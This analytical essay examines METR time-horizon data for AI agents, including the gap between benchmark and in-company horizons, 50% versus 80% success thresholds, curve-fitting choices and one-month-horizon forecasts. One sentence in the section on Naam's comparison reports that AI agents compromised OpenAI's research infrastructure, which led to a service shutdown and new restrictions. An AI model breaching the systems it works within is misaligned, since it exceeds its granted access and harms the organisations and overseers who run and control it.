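The 50% row is more reliable. October's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours lies within the range of task lengths OpenAI reported, while its 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far below that range and depends on the exact slope between two points. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under 8 months, but the 50% horizon would hardly change.

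### Naam's comparison

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends badly misrepresent how capable AI is at AI research. Naam reads the company data as showing an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times higher) and 6 hours for Google (41 times higher). Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

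There is clearly a gap between benchmark tasks and real research work, and Naam deserves credit for looking at what happens inside the companies. The factor of 33 is much less certain.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools. Some adjustment makes sense, but the result depends heavily on its size. If one task in ten was impossible for anyone, the October 80% horizon in the two-point calculation would rise from 16 minutes to 26. The calculation's 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since Naam's already includes an adjustment. Excusing failures on ambiguous tasks is also debatable, because a system that replaces researchers has to cope with ambiguous requests, if only by asking what they mean. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so 16 against 9 minutes probably isn't a fair comparison of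 the two companies.

The benchmark side of the ratio is also an inference. Naam uses a rule of thumb that every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimate of about 9 hours for OpenAI is more than double the longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart, which is 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

A bigger problem is that the two scales may measure different things. METR's task lengths reflect how long tasks take people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such experts, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale. The gap would then be a factor of 3.3 rather than 33, and the rest would come from whose time is being measured. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear whether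 its estimates are for experts or newcomers.

Correcting for this also changes the target. If "one month" means a month of an experienced insider's time, it could be ten months on METR's scale, and the longer target brings back the delay. A forecaster can use either insider time or METR's scale, but has to use the same one for the starting horizon and the target.

Horizons of 9 and 16 minutes also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes with task length. If research tasks behave the same way, a small difference in ability could separate a 9-minute horizon from a 30-minute one, and the ratio of the horizons would overstate the shortfall.

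Naam's claim that the gap is growing is based on four months of data. At 131 days per doubling, the benchmark trend predicts slightly less than one doubling in that time, so testing the claim means determining whether the 80% horizon, which is uncertain, doubled or grew by less. During those months, on 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, so agents may then have failed at things they could have done in June.

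### A constant gap or a growing one

If benchmark horizons are always 33 times longer than horizons at work, the work horizon follows the same curve 5.04 doublings later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of 18 months. In the running example, where a doubling takes 131 days, the delay is 22 months, which moves the date for a one-month horizon from September 2027 to late June 2029. This assumes that the factor of 33, which Naam calculated at 80 percent success, also holds at 50 percent. With a gap of 3.3, the delay in the running example is only seven and a half months.

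A constant gap delays every target by the same amount. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that differences in how people estimate task lengths mostly produce constant gaps, because errors in the human times changed the horizons far more than they changed the doubling time.

The gap grows if ability at real work improves more slowly than benchmark performance. This could well happen if companies keep training models mainly on problems that a computer can check. The delay is then longer for more distant targets. The last column below starts from a gap of 33 in mid-October 2026 and assumes that the work horizon doubles every 262 days, half as fast as the benchmark horizon.

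| Target horizon | Benchmark trend | Constant gap of 33 | Growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | December 2026 | October 2028 | September 2030 |
| One month | September 2027 | June 2029 | March 2032 |
| One year | December 2028 | October 2030 | October 2034 |

For a one-week horizon, the growing gap costs almost four years. For a one-year horizon, it costs almost six.

OpenAI's data fit a constant or slowly growing gap better. At a 50% success rate, the work horizon doubled in about 5 months, compared with 4.3 months for the benchmark trend. The ratio of the benchmark horizon to the work horizon rose from about 11 in March to 13 in October, but noise or a shift in the mix of tasks could explain a change this small. The figures at an 80% success rate do point to a growing gap, as Naam says, but changing a single success rate by two percentage points would remove most of that evidence.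 Seven months of data from one company can't rule out a growing gap, and Google's data can't help because they cover only one period.

A projection can also start from the work data instead of the benchmark. One month is 6.2 doublings above OpenAI's figure of 2.2 hours for mid-October 2026. The horizon reaches one month in early January 2029 if it doubles every 131 days, as on the benchmark, and in late May 2029 if it doubles every 5 months, as estimated from OpenAI's own figures. These dates are 16 to 21 months later than the running example's, with a month measured the way OpenAI estimates human time.

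## Requiring 50 percent or 80 percent success

The projected date of 6 September 2027 is for a model that would succeed at about half of month-long tasks. If a threshold requires 80 percent success, the date moves to around July 2028. The length of the delay depends on how much shorter a model's 80 percent horizon is than its 50 percent horizon.

### The logistic curve and the horizon ratio

The logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results has this formula:

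success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^β)

The term (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^β is the odds of failure. When a task is as long as the 50% horizon, the odds equal 1, so success and failure are equally likely. The slope, β, differs from model to model. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure. If β is smaller, the curve is flatter and the odds rise more slowly with length.

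A model with an 80 percent success rate fails once for every four successes, so its odds of failure are one quarter. Setting the term equal to one quarter and solving for the task length gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 4^(1/β)

The 50 percent horizon is therefore 4^(1/β) times the 80 percent horizon. This factor is 4 when β is 1, 5 when β is 0.86, and 10 when β is 0.60.

To project a date at 80% success, the forecaster divides the starting 50% horizon by the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which adds log₂(ratio) doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. A ratio of 5 adds 2.32 doublings, or 304 days at 131 days each, and moves the running example to 6 July 2028. A ratio of 10 adds 3.32 doublings and moves it to mid-November 2028.

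If every model has the same slope, the ratio is constant, so the 80% trend has the same doubling time as the 50% trend and reaches every target task length 304 days later.

If the slope changes over time, so does the doubling time of the 80% horizon. Suppose the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon starts at 5 and doubles every two years, because reliability improves more slowly than the ability to complete longer tasks. The 80% horizon then doubles every 160 days instead of every 131, and the projected date slips to the end of January 2029. If the ratio halves every two years instead, the 80% horizon doubles every 111 days and the date is February 2028.

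### The ratios METR has measured

In the 2025 data the two trends were almost parallel. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 204 days at 80 percent and 207 days at 50 percent. The same proportional difference would move the running example by only two weeks. In 2026 METR still described the two trends as very similar.

The ratios for individual models are much less steady. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined data in which the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10.

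Claude Mythos doesn't fit the pattern suggested by those two models, in which reliability falls behind. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* puts its 80% horizon at 3 to 4 hours, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 16 hours, so the ratio is back to between 4 and 5. The ratio could be higher, because 16 hours is TH1.1's limit.

Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the running example, is probably somewhere in between. A METR researcher, commenting on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what appears to be this model. Its 50% horizon is 320 minutes, so the ratio is 7.6 and the projected date is late September 2028. But using that ratio means assuming that one model's slope will persist for years, and the evidence on how METR fits these slopes is a good reason not to assume that.

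### Why the 80% horizon is less certain

METR corrected its slopes in March 2026. Until then, its fitting procedure penalised large values of β. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard way to stop a fit from reacting too strongly to a few data points, but METR's was a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat.

A curve that is too flat understates the 80 percent horizon of nearly every model. At 50 percent, it understated the horizons of weak models and overstated those of strong ones. For the strongest models, the correction therefore lowered the 50 percent horizon and raised the 80 percent horizon, narrowing the gap between them. METR notes that the correction changed the 80 percent horizons of earlier models more than those of recent ones. Because it generally raised these horizons, it should also have made the 80 percent trend a little less steep.

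A similar distortion remains in the corrected version. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, but the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. If a model passes 90 percent of a group of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9 percent, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make those failures more probable. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at the long end.

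To test how much failures on short tasks matter, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A few failures on tasks lasting minutes had therefore raised the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from about 4 to about 10.

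METR also tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With that curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 5 times its 80% horizon.

The most useful finding for a forecaster is that estimating a separate slope for each model makes predictions worse, so the differences in slope appear to be mostly noise. If the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons is the same for all models, both horizons have the same doubling time, and the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length a fixed delay after the 50 percent horizon.

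Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some tasks labelled as taking 30 minutes must really take two hours, and a model that fails them looks unreliable on 30-minute tasks.

To estimate the effect, METR added further noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows how this adjustment changes the ratio for Opus 4.6, and the last column applies the adjusted ratio to the running example.

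| Curve | Ratio as fitted | Ratio after noise adjustment | Projected date at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 10 | 6.0 | August 2028 |
| Logistic curve with success capped at 99.5 percent | 9 | 5.0 | July 2028 |
| Logistic curve with one slope for all models | 5 | 5.2 | July 2028 |
| Weibull curve, which treats failure as a kind of death | 10 | 5.5 | July 2028 |

The adjusted ratios nearly agree and are close to the 2025 figure of 5. METR warns against relying on them too much. It can't rule out a correction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent to the leading models' 50 percent horizons. Still, two quite different arguments, the predictive test and the noise adjustment, support a ratio of 5 or 6, and the ratio of 10 comes from fits that correct for neither problem.

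The choice of tasks can also change a model's slope. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon also falls, from about 70 minutes to about 51, so the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon falls from 10 to about 8. For most other models, leaving those tasks out changes the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

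### A typical task and an average over tasks

Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons need a much bigger correction because they are about ten times too long. Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. In his model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount specific to that task.

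That random amount turns out to be large. A task that is one standard deviation harder than the average for its length is as hard as a task 4.7 times as long. "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" can therefore mean two things:

- On a one-hour task of average difficulty, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Moss calls this the typical horizon.
- Across all one-hour tasks, easy and hard, the model's success rate averages 80 percent. Moss calls this the marginal horizon.

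Suppose a model succeeds 99 percent of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80 percent on a typical one and 20 percent on a hard one. It meets the 80 percent standard for a typical task, but its average across the three is only 66 percent. Success on an easy task can be at most 20 points above 80 percent, while success on a hard one can be up to 80 points below. At 50 percent success, the gains and losses balance, so the typical and average definitions agree.

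For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes on a typical task and 0.8 minutes averaged over tasks (the marginal horizon). METR's figure is 15 minutes. With exponential growth, Moss's model projects a one-month horizon in September 2028 at 50 percent success, in February 2029 at 80 percent on a typical task, and in October 2030 at 80 percent averaged over tasks. Moss's baseline is a year later than the running example's, so only the gaps between these dates are comparable. A further tenfold cut in the running example's 80 percent horizon would move its projected date from July 2028 to September 2029.

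Moss is right that the average matters more in practice, because someone handing over a task rarely knows whether it is unusually hard for AI. But METR already comes close to measuring that average. A METR researcher replied that the points near one hour on METR's curve include every attempt at every task of about that length, so hard tasks already lower the curve. Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as typical, but did not agree that they are properly marginal.

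A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician attributes the disagreement to Moss treating tasks with guessed times the same as timed tasks, which makes errors in the guesses look like real variation in difficulty and shortens the marginal horizon. Moss found this plausible, and added that any careful estimate of 80% horizons from the public data would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

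The tenfold claim also conflicts with a simpler calculation in METR's note. One of the alternative fits is a local average, which estimates success at each task length from tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic shape. This is about as direct an estimate of the marginal horizon as the data allow. It gives about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, close to the logistic curve's 70. Moss's model put the leading models at roughly 6 minutes in December 2025, and two months of progress can't account for the difference.

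### A constant rate of failure

Ord proposed a simpler explanation of why success falls with task length. If an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

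One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps that must all succeed. That would mean agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

With a constant failure rate, there is no slope to estimate, and the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is always ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8, or about 3.1. This ratio adds 1.64 doublings to the running example and gives a date in early April 2028, three months earlier than the date a ratio of 5 gives.

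Ord found that this curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter to estimate, but later evidence counts against it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on, after Gus Hamilton fitted more flexible Weibull curves to METR's data. Hamilton's shape parameters for the leading models imply ratios between 3.5 and 6.6, or dates between May and August 2028.

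Zhao shows that these curves can't establish how the failure rate changes within a task. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the failure rate will seem to decline even if it is constant within every task. Ord raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote. The cause of the apparent decline doesn't affect the date at 80 percent, which comes from the observed curve. It matters more at very high success rates, where there is little data and the forecaster has to rely on the shape of the curve.

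| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, ratio 5 | Logistic curve, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | April 2028 | July 2028 | November 2028 |
| 90 percent | August 2028 | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| 99 percent | November 2029 | June 2030 | August 2031 |

All three curves start from the same 50 percent horizon and grow at the same rate. Their projected dates differ by seven months at 80 percent success and by 21 months at 99 percent.

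METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It says it would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the estimate far more than they do at 50 or 80 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks in a suite are impossible, a perfect model scores 98 percent and has no 99% horizon. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, but the level is unknown.

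### Choosing a success rate for a threshold

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50 percent a low bar. He considers reliability the key problem with generative AI and argues that a chart of 50 percent horizons doesn't address it. He also dismisses the worry that Claude Mythos has outgrown METR's tasks, because he says they leave plenty of room at 80 percent success and even more at 95 percent.

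Forecasters could make more use of the extra room the 80% horizon has below the test suite's limit. On the running example's curve, the 50% horizon reached TH1.1's 16-hour limit in June 2026. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon doesn't reach that limit until April 2027. METR can therefore keep checking the 80% trend against real results for ten months after the 50% trend has passed the limit.

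Whether 50 percent is too low depends on the consequences of a failure. As a reader commented under Marcus's post, a 50 percent success rate is transformative if a person checks the output before using it, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer.

The time an agent saves depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The share of working time saved is the success rate minus the ratio of checking time to the time the task takes by hand. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, the researcher saves 40 percent at a 50 percent success rate and 70 percent at an 80 percent success rate. If checking takes half as long, the savings are zero and 30 percent.

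A 50% horizon is a reasonable basis for a threshold about assistance, such as OpenAI's High level, when the work is code with good automatic tests. It is a poor basis for work like designing an evaluation, where judging the result can take nearly as long as doing the work.

Retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5 percent of the time. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon, so even unlimited retries would raise its success rate on these tasks to only about 67 percent. Zhao cites a consistent finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's repeated attempts at a METR task all succeed or all fail in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts were independent.

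The same agreement between attempts makes consistency easier to achieve. A stricter requirement than a single success is four successes in four attempts. If attempts were independent and the horizon ratio were 5, the task length at which a model meets this requirement half the time would be about seven times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. In the running example, this smaller reduction delays the projected date by a little over five months.

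A model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, so a lab that learns which ones can give them to people. Anthropic's threshold of full substitution rules this out because no researchers are left to take over those tasks, and large training runs are too expensive to repeat freely. Requiring 99 percent success would be odd, since human researchers also fail at month-long projects. Kwa and colleagues can't rule out that a one-month horizon at 50 percent would already be transformative. But for a threshold that requires replacing the staff, 80 percent is the better of the two success rates METR measures. If the 50 percent horizon is 5 or 6 times as long as the 80 percent horizon, the running example reaches one month at 80 percent in July or August 2028.

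## Choosing which years and models to fit

The running example's dates, September 2027 at 50 percent success and July or August 2028 at 80 percent, assume that horizons double every 131 days. METR got that figure by fitting models released since 2023. The 50 percent date becomes late July 2028 with METR's doubling time for models released since 2019, and early February 2027 with its doubling time for those released since 2024.

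### From a chart to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues fit their trend by ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a straight line through scattered points. With horizons on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the line is:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1 ÷ b. A slope of 0.00763 doublings per day means one doubling every 131 days.

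Least squares chooses the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. If t is a model's release date, y is the logarithm of its horizon, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of each, the slope is:

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

The sum multiplies each horizon by the distance between its model's release date and the average date. The oldest and newest models therefore affect the slope most, and models from the middle of the window hardly affect it. The method also gives a very noisy measurement the same weight as a precise one. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting the models differently made little difference, but the best models were then still well below the suite's ceiling.

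### Three fits to the same suite

| Fit window | Doubling time | 95 percent confidence interval | Projected date for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | none published (162 to 223 on TH1) | late July 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | early September 2027 |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | none published | early February 2027 |

Changing only the years included in the fit moves the projected date by nearly 18 months. The confidence interval for the 2023 fit covers only about nine months, from May 2027 to early February 2028, and the other two estimates both fall outside it. They can do so because the interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of years.

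A quoted doubling time is hard to interpret without knowing which years the fit covers. Newsroom America wrote in November 2026 that METR's original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months matches the later fit to models since 2023.

On TH1.1, the long window adds only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR reused their TH1 results because retesting them would have required significant changes to the software that gives models their tools. These three measurements lengthen the doubling time by 65 days because they are so far from the average date.

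Another reason starting in 2024 has a large effect is that it leaves out most of a slow stretch that a fit from 2023 includes. On TH1.1, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and only about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days.

### Long windows and short ones

A long window suits someone who thinks AI progress comes from a succession of methods, each taking over as the last one stops producing gains. GPT-2 learned by predicting text, while recent models also get a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check. If such shifts continue, the average pace across them is a better guide to the next several years than the pace of the latest one. Kwa and colleagues also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, excluding the very short tasks, agreed reasonably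 well with the trend since 2019.

However, a forecaster looking only two years ahead may care little about how fast OpenAI improved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because companies no longer train models the way OpenAI trained those. The oldest models' horizons also come from tasks lasting seconds, and Kwa and colleagues' original suite had a gap between these and the longer tasks, which limits how well it can measure horizons in that range.

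A short window reflects current methods but leaves few models to fit. TH1.1's trend since 2024 is fitted to at most ten models, and they aren't independent. Developers often build a new model on the previous one, and a training method that works at one company soon appears at others. Ten models may therefore provide much less information about the future pace than ten independent experiments would.

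The start date is also easy to choose badly. If someone sees the chart bend upward in 2024 and starts the line there, the slope will tend to be steep even if the bend is only noise. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the start date after seeing the data. It is safer to fix a rule beforehand, such as always using the last three years, or to show the result for every reasonable starting year.

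A later start can give a slower trend. METR's January table has new values for five models released in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line through these five gives a doubling time of 118 days, longer than the 89 days for 2024 onward. Starting the fit with o3, released seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raises the doubling time to 136 days and moves the projected date from early July to the beginning of October 2027.

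For a single central estimate in January 2026, I would rank the 2023 window first, but the case for it is practical.

All its points come from TH1.1, and it includes both the slow and the fast stretch. It is also the only one of the three with a published interval on that suite.

### How far one model can pull the line

The newest model strongly affects the slope, and its horizon is usually the least certain. The table shows the doubling time and projected date at each end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval, first with the five models from 2025 and then with the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 added. The projection starts from the same Opus 4.5 horizon used in the fit.

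| Opus 4.5's horizon | Five models from 2025 | Seven models, including GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | 188 days, December 2028 | 146 days, April 2028 |
| 320 minutes | 118 days, July 2027 | 138 days, October 2027 |
| 729 minutes | 79 days, September 2026 | 128 days, March 2027 |

If the fit uses only the 2025 models, uncertainty about one model's horizon shifts the projected date by more than two years. Adding two older models reduces that shift to about a year, because they constrain the slope of the fitted line.

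These ranges are somewhat too wide, because errors in the horizons are correlated. If Opus 4.5's horizon is too high, GPT-5's probably is too, and the slope changes less than the table shows. But part of the error is specific to the newest model, whose horizon is closest to the suite's ceiling and so most sensitive to modelling assumptions.

Lee raised this problem in April 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon came out well above the earlier trend. It was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had been released only two months earlier. Lee wrote that the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate was too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

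### Which models count

METR fits its trend line to the models that set a record when they came out. This suits a forecast about thresholds, because the best model will reach a threshold before the average one does. METR counts 11 of the 14 models on TH1.1 as record-setters, and it counted 17 of 33 on TH1.

Records are biased upward, though, because when two models are equally good, the one with the luckier test results is more likely to set the record. Measurements are noisier near the ceiling of a suite, so luck probably raises the newest records most and makes the line a little too steep. If luck raised every record by the same amount, the line would be higher but no steeper.

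Fitting every model would reduce this bias, but the line would then include small, cheap models that were not designed to be the best, and it would depend on which models METR chose to test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR mainly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. METR left some models out of TH1.1 because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. That is a sensible way to save effort when fitting only record-setting models, but it makes TH1.1 a poor basis for fitting all models.

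Some leading models are missing from the data too. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. If any of them would have set a record, the fitted line lacks a recent point, and recent points affect the projection most.

Including unreleased models can also change the estimated pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that adding recent ones raised one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A forecaster who adds unreleased models only for the latest year, and dates them by when staff began using them, will make the trend line steeper even if the pace hasn't changed. To avoid this, the forecaster would need to date the older models the same way.

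### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from its existing data. For the trend in their paper, Kwa and colleagues drew task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. They did this 10,000 times and measured how much the doubling time varied.

The interval covers chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and in individual attempts. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval does not account for errors in the human times or for the choice of a logistic curve, the list of models and the starting year.

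For their one-month forecast, Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models, tried ten combinations of statistical settings, and multiplied every task length by a random factor to simulate errors in the human completion times. None of these tests allows for a future change in the trend.

### What forecasters did with the choice

The choice of years already affected the projected date in the first METR paper, from March 2025. In its revised version, Kwa and colleagues used the trend since 2019 to project a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their separate projection from the 2024–2025 trend put the date as soon as early 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on only seven frontier models.

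Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), written after GPT-5's release, gives a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt noted that a single jump with o3 could explain the fast 2025 figure, with progress since then closer to the historical average. The 2025 figure also depends on how models are dated. Greenblatt used public release dates, which put o3 in 2025, although OpenAI had first shown it in December 2024.

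Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, rather than at any of the three rates. At that pace, models would reach a two-week horizon at 50 percent success around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the date would have been July 2027 with a doubling every 135 days, and July 2028 with one every 210 days.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar compromise on 14 January 2026 but stayed closer to the long-run trend. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

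Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. To get from 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of December, the horizon has to double about every 108 days, which is close to the fast end of METR's interval for the 2023 window.

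Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but other evidence supported the revision. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had built programs such as a web browser and a C compiler. This is good evidence that 24 hours was too low, but much weaker evidence for choosing between 60 and 150 hours.

### Measurements since January 2026

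The next table extends the running example from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at each of the three doubling times.

| Fit window | Early February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 6.9 hours | 9.6 hours | 20 hours |
| 2023 onward | 7.8 hours | 12.8 hours | 39 hours |
| 2024 onward | 9.4 hours | 19.3 hours | 100 hours |

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was above all three lines in February, but its interval contains all three. In May, METR put the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, which is well above the line for 2019 onward and between the other two, though it is at TH1.1's limit. Todd's index-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours fits the middle line much better than the other two.

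The long window has therefore done worst so far, but there are too few results to choose between the other two. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. That finding is compatible with a doubling time of 89, 131 or 196 days, so a forecaster who moves to TH2 still has to choose a window. Whether the fastest of these rates can last is a separate question.

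## Deciding whether the recent faster doubling is trend or noise

In the running example, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give dates from February 2027 to July 2028 for a one-month horizon. Choosing among them requires a judgement about the speed-up since 2024. Arguments about the speed-up often conflate three questions: whether measured horizons grew faster, whether the models' ability grew faster, and whether the faster rate will last. The make-up of METR's tasks could make measured horizons grow faster even if ability improved at a steady pace, and a real speed-up in ability could still be temporary.

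### Did measured horizons grow faster?

The speed-up looks smaller when measured in doublings than in doubling times. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, the best model in late November 2025 would have had a horizon of just under two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, 1.5 doublings above that trend. At the bottom of its confidence interval, 170 minutes, it was 0.6 of a doubling above.

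To decide whether an excess like this is more than noise, a statistician compares one straight line through the logarithms of the horizons with a line that changes slope partway. The bent line has more parameters, so it fits the existing points at least as well even if the bend is imaginary. One remedy is to charge for the extra parameters, as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does:

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

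Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the line. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight line, the change of slope and its date, so with METR's 11 record-setting models on TH1.1, it has the lower BIC only if it cuts the RSS by more than 35 percent.

METR (2026) reported a faint sign of a bend in the trend when it released TH1.1. With the new results, the points since 2019 fit a straight line slightly less closely than before.

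The other remedy is to hide the later models and check which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relies mainly on this method, which it applied to four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index that Epoch built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

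Epoch tested eight curves on each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured the curve's error in predicting the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the test. For METR's horizons, the first round used models released up to January 2024.

Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index had sped up rather than followed a single line from 2023 onward. Across the three measures, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This places the break at the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 rather than on a particular day.

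More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the underlying gains are the same. Epoch therefore repeated the comparison using daily values filled in between releases, and its main conclusions held.

Epoch AI cautions that its study can't determine a growth rate, because several other curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well on individual measures. It ranked the curves by dropping observations and checking whether a different curve came out best, which is a rough stability check and not a formal test. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

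WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of work, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

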